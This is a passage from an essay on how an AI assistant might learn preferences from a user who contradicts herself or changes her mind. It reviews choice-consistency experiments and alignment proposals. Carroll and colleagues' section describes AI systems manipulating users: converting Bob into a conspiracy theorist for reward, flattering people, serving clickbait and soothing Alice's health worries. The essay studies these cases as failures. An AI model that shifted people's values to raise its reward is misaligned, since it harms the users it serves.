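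People might go along with any rule a researcher shows them. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck mixed in six control rules, each the opposite of a real one. Under the opposite of transitivity, someone who picks A over B and B over C should pick C over A, which is the cycle in the user's answers. Participants endorsed the control rules only about 10% of the time, so they weren't just agreeing to every rule.

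When participants broke an absurd control rule they had endorsed, however, they still changed their choices to fit it in 20% of cases and gave up the rule in 35%. As a crude estimate, 20 of the 47 percentage points for the real rules reflect a willingness to follow any rule one has endorsed, and the other 27 reflect the appeal of the rules themselves. The people who endorsed absurd rules may have been unusually careless or compliant, but the gap was similar among participants who had endorsed both a rule and its opposite. They changed their choices to fit the real rule in 40% of violations and the control rule in 19%.

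### Which contradictions people correct

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed these results one rule at a time. They also accounted for each participant having made many choices, which the original tests had treated as independent. For each person, they calculated the share of a rule's violations that the person removed by changing choices, and compared it with the share for the opposite rule. People clearly corrected a larger share of violations of the real rule in only two cases, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

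This doesn't show that people were content to break the other four rules. Participants corrected 79% of their violations of consistency, but so few people endorsed its opposite that the comparison is based on only seven violations. The evidence is stronger for independence, because Nielsen and Rehbeck had also tested that rule online with 500 people. Those participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of violations, the same rate as for its opposite.

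Bayle and colleagues ran a new online experiment with 451 people that tested only independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this rule, a user who picks her current job from all three options must still pick it if the employer withdraws the halfway post. The table compares the new results with the original results for the same rule. The effect sizes express the gap between the real rule and its opposite on a standard scale, where about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

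| Measure | Original laboratory study | Online replication |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed the rule | 83% | 78% |
| Endorsed its opposite | 12% | 51% |
| Effect size for endorsement (Cohen's h) | 1.62 | 0.56 |
| Average share of violations corrected, real rule | 71% | 21% |
| Average share of violations corrected, opposite rule | 17% | 7% |
| Effect size for correction (Cohen's d) | 1.30 | 0.50 |

The effect also appeared online, but it was much smaller. Online participants corrected only about a fifth of their violations by changing their choices. At least 29% of participants must also have endorsed both the rule and its opposite, which suggests that many were confused or not paying attention. A user deciding about her own job has more reason to concentrate, but a user shown dozens of contradictions about small matters might respond much as the online participants did.

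Bayle and colleagues suspect that people correct the violations they can easily see. Transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives concern plain choices between options, whereas three of the other rules involve combining lotteries. For example, if the user prefers her current job to the new one, independence requires her to prefer a coin flip between her current job and redundancy to a coin flip between the new job and redundancy. To see why, she has to notice that tails means redundancy in both flips.

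An earlier study, *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020), tried to make such rules easier to follow. It split the independence axiom into six simpler rules and used only probabilities of 25% and 50% in hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, which 596 Cornell students made. When two choices conflicted, the students saw both on one screen, said whether it made sense to choose the same way in each, and could change one, both or neither. Students whose choices formed a cycle could rank the options or decline to rank them.

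Students revised their conflicting choices in 46% of cases, no higher than Nielsen and Rehbeck's overall figure. But Benjamin and colleagues gave them several chances to reconsider, and 237 students returned for a second session two to four weeks later. By the end of that session, conflicts between different presentations of the same choice had fallen from 22.4% of the possible cases to 8.4%, and cycles from 38.1% to 5.3%. The study can't separate the effect of simpler rules from the effect of extra chances, but an assistant could use both by explaining a complicated contradiction in small steps and returning to it on another day.

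### Violations people defend

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, 2026) used a similar design to Nielsen and Rehbeck but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They suspected that the absurd control rules in the earlier study had made the real rules look attractive by comparison, and that its display had hidden the reasons someone might have for breaking a rule. So they dropped the control rules, called the real ones "choice assistants", and showed 237 participants in Bonn what each lottery would pay in each event.

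In one pair, the first lottery had slightly better odds overall, but there was a 20% chance that it would pay nothing when the second would have paid €30. Someone who expects to regret that outcome bitterly might knowingly break the rule of stochastic dominance by choosing the second lottery.

After making their choices, participants reviewed everything related to a rule together, including choices that obeyed it. Herweg and colleagues count a violation as a mistake if the person corrected it and endorsed the rule at the end, and as intentional if the person kept it and rejected the rule. Of the violations that fit either description, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

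Much of the disagreement with the earlier study arises because the two studies count different cases. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise only if they had endorsed the rule they broke, which leaves out anyone who broke a rule because they disliked it. Herweg and colleagues include those people, but their 70–30 split leaves out people who endorsed a rule at the end and still broke it. Of all the cases in which a person broke a rule before or after revising, 43% were intentional, 19% were mistakes and 38% fitted neither description.

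The studies conflict on transitivity. Bayle and colleagues conclude that people see cycles as mistakes, but the participants in Bonn defended their cycles significantly more often than they corrected them. The choice of lotteries may explain the difference. Bayle and colleagues point out that in two of the original transitivity tests, one lottery was clearly better than the others, so a cycle was probably a slip. Herweg and colleagues chose lotteries that gave people some reason to break the rule. The user's cycle involves trade-offs between money and evenings, so the assistant shouldn't assume she will want to correct it.

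People also stand by violations of independence after reading arguments against them. In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people arguments for and against independence, and few changed their hypothetical choices. Humphrey and Kruse found similar results in 2024 and 2025, in studies that Herweg and colleagues describe as meeting modern experimental standards. In these studies, a violation looks like a mistake if the person abandons it after reading the arguments against it.

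William Harbaugh, Kate Krause and Lise Vesterlund found another persistent inconsistency in *The Fourfold Pattern of Risk Attitudes in Choice and Pricing Tasks* (2010). Their participants priced gambles and also chose between each gamble and a sure sum equal to its average payoff. The prices implied different attitudes to risk than the choices did, and the difference remained after participants had reviewed their decisions and had a chance to change them. If carelessness had caused the difference, the review should have reduced it. An assistant that learns a user's values from both prices and choices may therefore find conflicts that the user can't resolve by reviewing her answers.

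Even the Cornell students kept breaking one rule, which says that outcomes that might have happened but didn't should make no difference to a choice. Benjamin and colleagues found that violations of this rule did not decline over repeated rounds, although violations of the other rules became much rarer. Regret also depends on what might have happened, so these students may have shared a concern with some of the participants in Bonn.

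These studies use the word "mistake" in different ways, which makes their percentages hard to compare.

| Study | What counts as a mistake | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Rehbeck | A conflict that the person removes by changing the choices or giving up the endorsed rule | People changed the choices in 47% of violations and gave up the rule in 13% |
| Bayle and colleagues | A violation of a kind that people correct more often for the real rule than for its opposite | This holds clearly for two rules out of six |
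| Herweg and colleagues | A violation that the person corrects while endorsing the rule at the end | About 30% of clear cases |
| Benjamin and colleagues | A first choice that the person revises on reflection | Most contradictions disappeared, except those about might-have-beens |
| Slovic and Tversky; Humphrey and Kruse | A choice that the person abandons after reading an argument against it | Violations of independence mostly persisted |

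### Whether pressure to be consistent creates preferences

The user might change an answer just to end the discomfort of being told she contradicted herself, or because she assumes the assistant knows best. If she had no settled preference among the three jobs, the assistant's explanation would then have helped create the ranking it recorded. She might defend that ranking sincerely, as people in choice-blindness experiments defend choices they never made.

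The online test of independence partly supports this objection. Participants corrected their choices to fit the rule as often as to fit its opposite, so the merits of the rule can't explain the corrections. Those who scored below average on a test of careful thinking changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of cases and gave it up in 17%. Those with above-average scores did both about equally often. Participants who went along with independence also made their first click after 28 seconds, compared with 41 for those who gave it up.

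Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that the faster participants may have had a stronger preference for the rule or used it to settle choices they found hard. One participant said that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest, and that they had changed them all to follow it. This is a sensible way for someone who is nearly indifferent to decide, but an assistant would be wrong to record the result as a firm preference.

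Benjamin and colleagues accept that any method of explaining contradictions puts some pressure on people to be consistent. To measure part of this pressure, they asked students to reconsider pairs of choices that already agreed. The students changed only 1.9% of these, compared with 46% of the conflicting pairs, so being asked to reconsider was rarely enough on its own to make them change their answers. The comparison doesn't rule out pressure from seeing a contradiction, because students saw one only when their choices conflicted.

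A better reply is that people resist the pressure when they have a reason to. The Cornell students corrected most of their contradictions but kept the ones about what might have happened, even though the screens invited them to reconsider those too. Participants in Ohio gave up absurd rules more often than they changed their choices to fit them. If discomfort alone produced the corrections, people should have corrected different kinds of contradiction at more similar rates.

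I find this reply convincing evidence that many people want their choices to follow certain simple rules. It doesn't show that they end up with the right choices, because a person who wants to be consistent still has to choose which answer to change. All three ways of fixing the user's cycle satisfy transitivity, but each would give her a different job. The experiments measured how often people restored consistency, but had no independent record of their values to compare the results with.

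With a single user, an assistant can avoid suggesting which answer looks wrong, and it can sometimes ask her to reconsider answers that already agree, to see how readily she changes her mind when asked. After she resolves a contradiction, it can wait a few days and ask a new question that depends on the same trade-off. If she now ranks the halfway post first, for example, she should also turn down another job that offers a similar rise for a similar loss of evenings beyond that point. If her new answer fits one of the rejected repairs better, the assistant has reason to doubt the resolution. If it fits the one she chose, the preference has at least lasted, though she may still have formed it during the first conversation.

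### Contradictions the user keeps

Participants in Ohio left just over a third of their contradictions unresolved, and some of them were probably tired. They left 31% unresolved the first time they faced a conflict with a given rule and 40% the last time, though this difference could be due to chance. In a version where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves instead of following a rule, participants had more conflicts to review, and the figure rose from 33% to 65%. An assistant should therefore raise the contradictions that matter most before the user loses patience, and let her put off the rest.

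Other people may keep a contradiction because they believe both sides. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite an argument by the economist Itzhak Gilboa and colleagues that a person can reasonably accept a general rule and still make an exception to it. The user may agree that preferences should normally form a ranking and still stand by all three of her answers about the jobs. In that case, no ordinary reward function fits her answers.

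Some contradictions don't affect which option is best, as when the user prefers a trial period to all three jobs. The assistant can check for this by finding the best option under every possible repair, and ask her to resolve the contradiction only if different repairs lead to different best options.

When they do disagree, the assistant can keep all of them open and weight them by how sure she is of each answer. Suppose a job is worth 1 if it comes first in her ranking, 0.5 if it comes second and 0 if it comes last. With equal weights, all three jobs average 0.5, so the cycle gives no guidance. But suppose she is least sure that she prefers the new job to her current one, and the assistant gives a 50% probability to reversing that answer. If it gives 30% to reversing her choice of the current job over the halfway post, and 20% to reversing her choice of the halfway post over the new job,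 the averages are

- current job: 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.60
- halfway post: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.55
- new job: 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.35

The new job is now well behind the other two, so the assistant can ask its next question about those. These weights depend on how certain she thinks she is, which may also be unreliable, so the assistant shouldn't rely much on the gap between 0.60 and 0.55.

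The user may also have a reason that removes the contradiction. She might explain that she would regret taking the halfway post if she could have kept all her evenings, but not if the only alternative was the new job. The halfway post is then a different outcome depending on what she turned down, so her answers no longer form a cycle. An assistant should be careful with such explanations, because treating every choice as a special case could explain away any contradiction. It can test this one by asking what she would choose if she would never learn what the other option had been. If regret is the real reason, at least one of her answers should change.

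Her employer wants her to choose once from all three jobs, so the assistant can ask her the same question, with the jobs side by side, even if she never reconciles her answers about the pairs. She may pick the halfway post partly because it sits between two extremes, so it would be worth asking again with the options in a different order.

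## Deciding which answer counts after a change of mind

Suppose the user has chosen her evenings on three days and then, on Wednesday, chooses the money. Under Kosoy's original proposal, the AI simply believes the later answer.

The rule works when the user has learned something in the meantime. She may have discovered that the new office is next to her children's school, or stayed late at her current office a few times and minded it less than she expected. Her Wednesday answer then draws on what she learned as well as everything she knew before.

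But a later answer can also come from a worse state of mind. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that hunger and arousal change how impatient people are and how they judge risks, and that scarcity makes them favour immediate relief. If the user answers on Wednesday after a bad night and an unexpected bill, she knows no more about her evenings than she did on Saturday. The rule works worst when someone is manipulating her, because whoever talks to her last has the most influence on what the assistant believes, so one persuasive call from her employer could outweigh everything she said the week before.

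The assistant may also have changed her answer by rewording the question. In a version of their delivery game where chance affected the vehicle's moves, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked some participants "Which path do you prefer?" and others "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The extra words significantly shifted people's answers, though not towards the model of preference the researchers intended.

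How far the assistant should trust the latest answer depends on how likely it is that she learned something. If she did, suppose her Wednesday answer is 90% likely to be right. If she has had one preference all along and answers wrongly 14% of the time, three answers for the evenings and one for the money leave only a 3% chance that she prefers the money. Let q be the probability that she learned something. The chance that the money is the right answer is then

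0.90q + 0.03(1 − q)

This passes 50% when q reaches about 0.54, so the assistant should switch only if it thinks learning is the more likely explanation. Under Kosoy's rule, it would switch every time. Asking the user what has changed since Saturday would help it estimate q.

### Weighting answers by age

A gentler version of the rule keeps the old answers but gives them less weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this when they train language models on comparisons collected over a long period. If the present is time T, a comparison from time t gets the weight

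γ^(T − t − 1)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, the newest comparison has full weight and one made 14 steps earlier has just under half. As γ approaches 1, every comparison counts equally. As it approaches 0, only the newest counts, which is Kosoy's rule.

Suppose the user answers once a day for ten days and picks the evenings seven times. With γ = 0.8, the weighted share for the evenings is 89% if those seven answers came last and 45% if they came first. Giving recent answers more weight is sensible if she was learning. But if she picked the money on the last three days because she was exhausted, the weighting makes her exhaustion look like a preference for money.

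Son and colleagues tested their method on the language model Llama 2. In one experiment, they labelled 10,000 comparisons, switching from one automatic scoring system to another at a certain date. When the two systems disagreed on most comparisons and the switch came late, weighting comparisons by age improved accuracy by as much as 20% over methods that ignored dates. In another experiment, they gradually shifted survey opinions from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The weighted method predicted the final opinions more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for the unweighted methods. It also did no worse than they did when nothing had changed.

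They prove a guarantee for a simplified kind of model. The shortfall grows at most with the square root of the total drift in preferences and shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. The best γ depends on the total drift, and the proof assumes that the developer knows an upper limit on that drift. A developer with thousands of users might estimate the limit from past data, but an assistant with one user would have to guess how much she will change.

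A more basic limitation is that the researchers simulated the drift instead of studying people who changed their minds. They then tested each model against the final set of preferences, so the most recent labels were correct by construction. The experiments show that weighting by age can track a change efficiently, but they can't show that an AI should follow the change.

Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend different methods for different causes of inconsistency, so the developer has to know the cause before choosing a method. Giving more weight to recent answers suits a person whose values have developed, while a method that tolerates random errors suits a person whose answers merely fluctuate.

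### The user at each moment as a separate player

Kosoy's later treatment doesn't choose one answer to stand for the user at all times. She starts from dynamic inconsistency, in which a person prefers a plan at one time and rejects it later although she has learned nothing relevant. Economists usually apply the idea to preferences. Kosoy extends it to beliefs, so that a user's opinions can also change in ways that no rule for handling evidence explains. Her construction has six steps:

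1. Treat the user at each moment as a separate player in a game. A "moment" is a complete history of what the AI has done and observed, so the user after a good week and the user after a bad week are different players even on the same date.
2. Give each player her own beliefs and her own reward function. She may be unsure what that reward function is.
3. Let each player choose the AI's action at her moment. Together, the choices make up a policy for the AI, which is the outcome of the game.
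4. Score the policy for each player by the reward she expects from it, using the beliefs and reward function she has at that moment.
5. Find an equilibrium, meaning a policy in which no player would gain by changing her own move while the others keep theirs.
6. For every moment that actually occurs, measure how far the AI's action falls short of the equilibrium value, and add up the shortfalls.

The AI's regret is the sum of its Bellman errors. Each Bellman error is the value of the best available action minus the value of the action taken, where both values include later consequences.

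Suppose the assistant manages the user's calendar and decides, on Monday and again on Thursday, whether she works late (A) or goes home (B). On Monday she values A at 5 and B at 3. On Thursday she values A at 2 and B at 4, whatever happened on Monday.

| Monday, Thursday | Monday's shortfall | Thursday's shortfall | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, A | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B, B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
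| B, A | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The user's values on Monday already take into account what she will choose on Thursday. For example, she might value Monday's extra pay at 4 and a free Monday evening at 2, and add 1 to each for the free evening she will choose on Thursday. The assistant calculates these values by starting with the last decision and working backwards. It then makes each decision using the values she holds that day. If it stuck to her Monday answer all week, its regret would be 2.

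In this example, the game's equilibrium policy and the rule of believing later answers lead to the same actions. They can differ when the user expects her judgement to get better or worse. If she expects to understand her values better by Thursday, the equilibrium policy favours actions that keep her options open until then. If she expects to be worn out and easily swayed, it gives her later answers less weight, which matters most when an action can't be undone. The rule can't take these expectations into account because it ranks answers only by date.

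The game doesn't protect her from every bad mood, because her beliefs on Thursday are the ones that count that day. If the rent is due and she has forgotten that she always panics about money on rent day, the assistant acts on her panic. It could reduce the problem by reminding her what she said the previous Saturday about rent days, because her beliefs would then include the warning.

The new measure equals the subjective regret that Kosoy started with if the user revises her beliefs correctly in light of the AI's observations, or never revises them. In other cases, a long game may have several equilibria, and a full theory would need a way to choose between them.

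Kosoy adds a second test for cases where the user's beliefs are too complex for the AI to model accurately. The test compares two scenarios leading up to a future event, such as the arrival of a better assistant. In the first, the AI follows its safe baseline policy until the event, and in the second it follows its learning algorithm. After the event, both continue with the policy that is best by the user's own beliefs. If the first scenario is worth 6 to the user and the second 4, the algorithm's "dangerousness" for that event is 2. Kosoy wants this figure to be close to zero or negative. For a fickle user, Kosoy would add up shortfalls as before, judging each by the user's beliefs and preferences at that moment.

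She thinks such a guarantee may be possible because an AI can check its predictions of the user's answers on a sample of questions, and return to the baseline when they fail. But she adds that if the scheme needs the AI to argue for and against its claims, as Dialogic RL does, the AI might predict the user's answer correctly and still be unable to rule out that another rebuttal would change it.

### Better beliefs and different values

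Kosoy also uses the game to specify which changes of mind an AI should encourage. A change is legitimate if it improves the user's beliefs about her own reward function and illegitimate if it alters the reward function itself.

The job offer can illustrate both. As before, staying is worth 8 and the new job 5 if evenings matter more to the user, and 4 and 9 if money does. Suppose she believes that evenings matter more to her, but money always has. If she finds this out and takes the new job, she gains 5 by the values she already had. Now suppose that evenings do matter more to her, but months of flattering messages about her career make her stop caring about her evenings. She takes the new job willingly, but she loses 3 by the values she had before the messages.

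The present player judges the future by her own reward function, so she gains when a later player understands that function better and usually loses when a later player pursues a different one. The equilibrium policy therefore has an incentive to help the user understand her reward function and to avoid changing it. This is an advantage over scoring a system only on how satisfied the user ends up, since flattery would raise that score.

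The same incentive applies to changes the AI didn't cause. If the user's friends were gradually making her more ambitious, an AI that protected her present reward function would have a reason to keep her away from them. Her present self might object to this, and the AI would then have to take the objection into account. But she would be protected from interference because she values her independence, which the distinction doesn't guarantee.

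### Whether an observer could tell the difference

In both versions of the job example, the user first chooses the evenings and later chooses the money. Her answers alone don't show whether her beliefs or her values changed. If she values a promotion at how likely she thinks it is to make her happy, multiplied by how much she cares about that happiness, then doubling either number doubles the promotion's value to her. This is a version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, with a change in beliefs or values in place of a bias.

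Real data have the same gap. Participants in the kidney study simplified their rules either because they were tired or because they had reflected. Keswani and colleagues argue that if they were tired, an AI should stick to the judgements they made when they considered everything. Otherwise, it should follow their later judgements.

The participants who kept using many features and contradicting themselves raise a similar problem. They may not have formed a view yet, in which case the AI should show them more cases and wait. Or they may have been weighing each case carefully because a life was at stake, in which case the AI could use their current views and point out the contradictions. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

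Knowing why the user changed her mind would help in many ordinary cases. The assistant could ask her to predict facts, such as how often she would get home before bedtime in the new job, and separately ask how much each of those evenings matters to her. If only her prediction has changed, the change is probably in her beliefs. The assistant could also ask whether her Saturday answer was a mistake. "Yes, I had the hours wrong" suggests that she has learned something, while "No, but I feel differently now" suggests that her values have changed.

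A person whose values have changed may sincerely describe the change as a discovery. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI that can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, and he wouldn't want the AI to show them to him even if he came to believe them. But if he sees them, he will become a conspiracy theorist and think the AI should always have shown them to him.

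In the second example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once she has exercised she is glad of the nudge and wants the AI to do the same whenever she is tired in future.

Most people would want the AI to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana. Yet the researchers gave both stories the same states, actions and numbers. Before the change, each person rates being left alone at 10 and the AI's intervention at −100; afterwards, they rate being left alone at −100 and the intervention at 100. Any formula that uses only these numbers must treat Bob and Diana alike, so it will get at least one of them wrong.

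Kosoy's model separates what a person believes from what they value, whereas Carroll and colleagues put preferences, beliefs and emotions into a single "cognitive state". Kanwal and Tran also separate beliefs from values, and propose that an AI should never act in a way that is expected to increase the factual errors in the beliefs on which a person's preferences depend. That rule would distinguish Bob, who comes to believe things that are false, from Diana, who may have been wrong about how she would feel after exercising. Kanwal and Tran also report from their earlier research that students' preferences about education can rest on mistaken theories of learning, and that correcting the theories changes the preferences.

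This is an improvement, but it works only when evidence can settle the disagreement. Kanwal and Tran say that their test covers factual errors and not moral disagreement. For example, facts about office hours can't determine how much an evening with one's children should count.

### Moral growth

The hardest cases for Kosoy's distinction are changes in values that people are glad of. Suppose that ten years ago, before the user had children, she cared about her career and very little about quiet evenings at home. She understood her own values perfectly well, but her priorities changed when she became a parent. By Kosoy's definition this change looks illegitimate, because her reward function changed. An AI serving her younger self would have had some reason to steer her away from it, but few parents would be grateful for that.

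Moral education raises the same difficulty. Kanwal and Tran trace the idea that people should deliberately shape desires back to Aristotle, who thought moral education works through habit. Schools still try to make children fairer and more tolerant, and doctors try to weaken the desire to smoke. A child who learns to share may have acquired a new value through practice and had no earlier belief about their values to correct.

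Kosoy could describe these as cases of learning. Perhaps the younger woman's deepest values always included closeness to other people, and parenthood taught her what that involved. This is sometimes plausible, particularly when a person says they had always sensed something was missing. But if every welcome change counts as the discovery of a deeper value, the definition excludes none of them. Bob could say he had always valued the truth and had finally found it. Somebody would have to decide which deeper values a person really has, and Kosoy's distinction was supposed to help with that decision.

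She could also reply that people often want to grow. If the younger woman wanted to become less selfish, her own reward function would favour the change, and the equilibrium policy could help with it. This reply is stronger because it doesn't rewrite her past values, and it probably covers therapy and much of adult education. But it gives the AI no reason to help change someone who doesn't want to change, such as a bully who is content as he is, even if he would later be ashamed of how he behaved.

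Writers also use the word "legitimate" differently. For Keswani and colleagues, a legitimate change in moral preferences can include adopting new values, and they would ignore changes caused by tiredness or inattention. Kosoy's definition excludes new values. An AI that follows her definition will be harder to corrupt but slower to accept that a person has really changed.

### Eight possible objectives

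Carroll and colleagues examine what happens if an AI pursues each of the obvious goals for a person whose preferences change. They don't try to define legitimate change. Their model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, extends the standard model of reinforcement learning by adding a set of cognitive states the person can be in, each with its own reward function. The AI's actions can change both the world and the person's cognitive state, so the designer must specify which reward functions to use to evaluate each step.

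A case is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could end up with. Bob's case is ambiguous because one version of him always wants conspiracies and the other never does. The researchers measure the AI's influence by comparing how the person's reward function changes with how it would have changed if the AI had done nothing.

Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man called Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it.

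| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | The AI gains by making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | The AI can do anything the person will end up approving of |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Later changes of mind count for nothing, and Derek stays a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts | The person's as it would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help anyone improve on that path, and may still push Derek into poetry |
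| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, provided the AI doesn't alter how it develops | Doing nothing is often the only option left |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | The AI may offer clickbait, and it can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every version the person could become | Doing nothing is often the only option left |

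Real-time reward sounds the most natural because it measures how happy people are with each moment at the time. Over three steps, leaving Bob alone gives a total reward of 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Showing him conspiracies every time gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, because the first one changes him and he enjoys the next two. An AI maximizing this total would therefore convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for people who can undergo one permanent change. If the change makes a higher long-run average reward possible, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to cause it.

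Planning over a shorter horizon removes some of these incentives and creates others. A system that plans only one step ahead will serve clickbait, which people click on but later resent, because it doesn't account for the loss of trust that a system planning further ahead could predict. Carroll and colleagues found no planning horizon that avoids every kind of unwanted influence.

Existing systems roughly match some of the rows. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time optimise something like real-time reward. Standard chatbot training on human feedback resembles optimising final reward, because people judge a response after reading it, by which time it may have flattered or misled them. In a related example, Alice asks her AI to help her eat better. The AI learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up content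 with her fast food, and her final judgement of the AI is favourable.

The last row, ParetoUD, allows the AI to influence someone only if every version of that person would consider the result at least as good as inaction. Among the policies that meet this condition, it selects one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. ParetoUD would permit lessons that both the ignorant and the educated student approve of. It would rule out any intervention with Bob, but also any with Diana.

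Kosoy's game, which isn't one of the eight objectives, handles Bob better than real-time reward does. The unconverted Bob judges the future by his own reward function. Over three steps, he values being left alone at 30. He values being shown the first conspiracy at −300, because his converted self would have the AI show him two more and he rates each of the three at −100. The AI would therefore leave him alone. It would also let Derek give up poetry once he hated it, because by then it would be acting on the preferences of the Derek who hates poetry.

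But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrives, the same reasoning implies that he will stay one. He rates every further conspiracy at 100 and every step without one at −100, so the AI's equilibrium policy is to keep supplying them. The game preserves whatever values the user has when it starts. Bob is most likely to change if he has some doubts, because the AI would then have a reason to help him examine his beliefs.

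Carroll and colleagues suspect that there is no definitive answer to what is best for a person whose preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because friends, teachers and parents regularly help such people without a theory of how to do it. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a person who gives bad advice usually reaches only a few others, while one AI model can influence millions of users in the same way.

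### Limits on how far an AI may move someone

Kanwal and Tran reply directly to this work. They think a rule that nearly always recommends inaction is of little use, since any system people use regularly will affect what they want. They would let an AI pursue the user's well-being within limits. The AI shouldn't create conflict between her immediate wants and her deeper commitments, leave her with a result she later rejects, change her preferences too much or make her factual beliefs less accurate. The less sure the AI is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

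The first of these limits suggests another reading of the job problem. Kanwal and Tran give the example of a person who pursues income to support their family until the extra work starts to undermine their family life. The user's Monday and Saturday answers may similarly reflect the same value, if she wants the money for her children's sake. In that case, the assistant should ask whether the extra income would do more for her children than the evenings would, rather than which answer came later.

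The requirement that she shouldn't reject the result is weaker than it sounds, because Kanwal and Tran judge it by her preferences at the end of the period. A converted Bob would pass. The main protection against that is the cap on influence, which compares her expected preferences under the AI with those she would have under some baseline. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two at time t, the AI must satisfy

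Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step

where B and δ are limits that somebody has to set. The sum counts a lasting change again at every step. If the assistant permanently shifts the weight she gives her evenings by one point on a hundred-point scale, it uses up 52 points in a year of weekly steps, while a ten-point shift that fades after a week uses only 10. Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to control the speed of change, but as written it controls distance. The AI could move her the full δ in one step, provided it went no further.

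A cap of this kind also treats good and bad influence alike. It would slow a flatterer, but also a teacher, unless the baseline already includes some teaching. Kanwal and Tran accept this and let the baseline vary, suggesting a human tutor as the comparison for educational systems. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing preferences involve addiction, violence or discrimination. For the job offer, a reasonable baseline might be a long talk with a friend who asks good questions and doesn't mind which job she takes.

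## Asking for a committed answer before an irreversible action

The user's employer wants a reply by Friday, whether or not the assistant has worked out which of her answers to trust. An acceptance will be hard to take back, and if she doesn't reply the offer lapses. Kosoy's original proposal for Dialogic RL includes a commitment mechanism for moments like this one:

1. The AI waits until it has to commit to an irreversible course of action that depends on the user's answer, and doesn't ask much earlier than that.
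2. It shows her the best trade-offs open to her for each answer she could give.
3. She gives a committed answer.
4. The AI acts on it.
5. If she changes her mind afterwards, the AI makes the best of the situation she is then in.

The name "commitment mechanism" can mislead, because it usually means a way of tying oneself to a decision in advance, often with a penalty for backing out. The Alignment Forum's *Commitment Mechanisms* page lists paying money and having one's failure posted automatically on social media as examples. Kosoy's user faces no penalty and can withdraw her answer at any time. The mechanism determines when the AI may act on an answer, but not whether anything should ever bind the user to one.

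Kosoy wants to give the user as much time to think as possible without making the AI too slow to respond to outside dangers. In the job example, the only danger is that the employer offers the job to someone else.

The assistant first has to find the step that can't be undone, which may not be the obvious one. Suppose the employer won't advertise the user's current post until two weeks after she accepts the new one. Accepting on Friday would keep both jobs open for two more weeks, while declining would immediately rule out the new one. She might think it dishonest to accept an offer she may soon back out of, so the assistant would have to ask about that too. But it shouldn't assume that declining is safe just because it leaves her life as it is.

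### Showing what each answer would lead to

Kosoy has the AI describe the Pareto frontier for the possible answers. A plan is on the frontier if no other plan does at least as well under every answer and better under at least one. The table uses the earlier figures for the job offer and adds made-up values for the halfway post.

| Plan | Value if evenings matter more | Value if money matters more | Most she could lose by choosing it |
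|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in current job | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Take new job | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Take halfway post | 6 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Trial period | 7.5 | 8.5 | 0.5 |

The trial is better than the halfway post whichever answer is right, so the halfway post is not on the frontier. If the employer refuses a trial, the halfway post returns to the frontier as the cautious choice. The assistant should therefore list the options at the last moment, when it knows which ones are still available.

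The user couldn't do much with these numbers, since they depend on what the assistant is trying to find out. She needs to know the pay, the number of free evenings and whether she could return to her old job. An assistant could easily leave out the last of these. If it compared only pay and evenings, it would drop a three-month secondment to the new job at slightly lower pay, because that looks strictly worse than the new job itself. Yet the secondment may be the best option for someone who expects to change her mind.

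### Recovering from a committed answer

Suppose she commits to the money, takes the new job and realises six weeks later that her evenings mattered more. Kosoy accepts that no algorithm can promise the best overall result in such a case, and asks instead for "subgame perfection", a term from game theory. A subgame is the rest of a game from some point onwards. A strategy is subgame perfect if it is the best available from every such point, including points the player reached only through a mistake.

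Staying in her old job would have been worth 8 to her, but someone else now has it. Carrying on in the new job is worth 5, resigning without another job is worth 4.5, and persuading her manager to let her work from home two evenings a week is worth 6.5. A subgame-perfect assistant helps her persuade the manager, which is the best option left, but she still ends up 1.5 worse off than if she had stayed in her old job.

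The requirement rules out two errors. An assistant could keep pursuing her career because she committed to it, or it could try to recover the lost 8 by any means, such as pressing the employer to dismiss her replacement.

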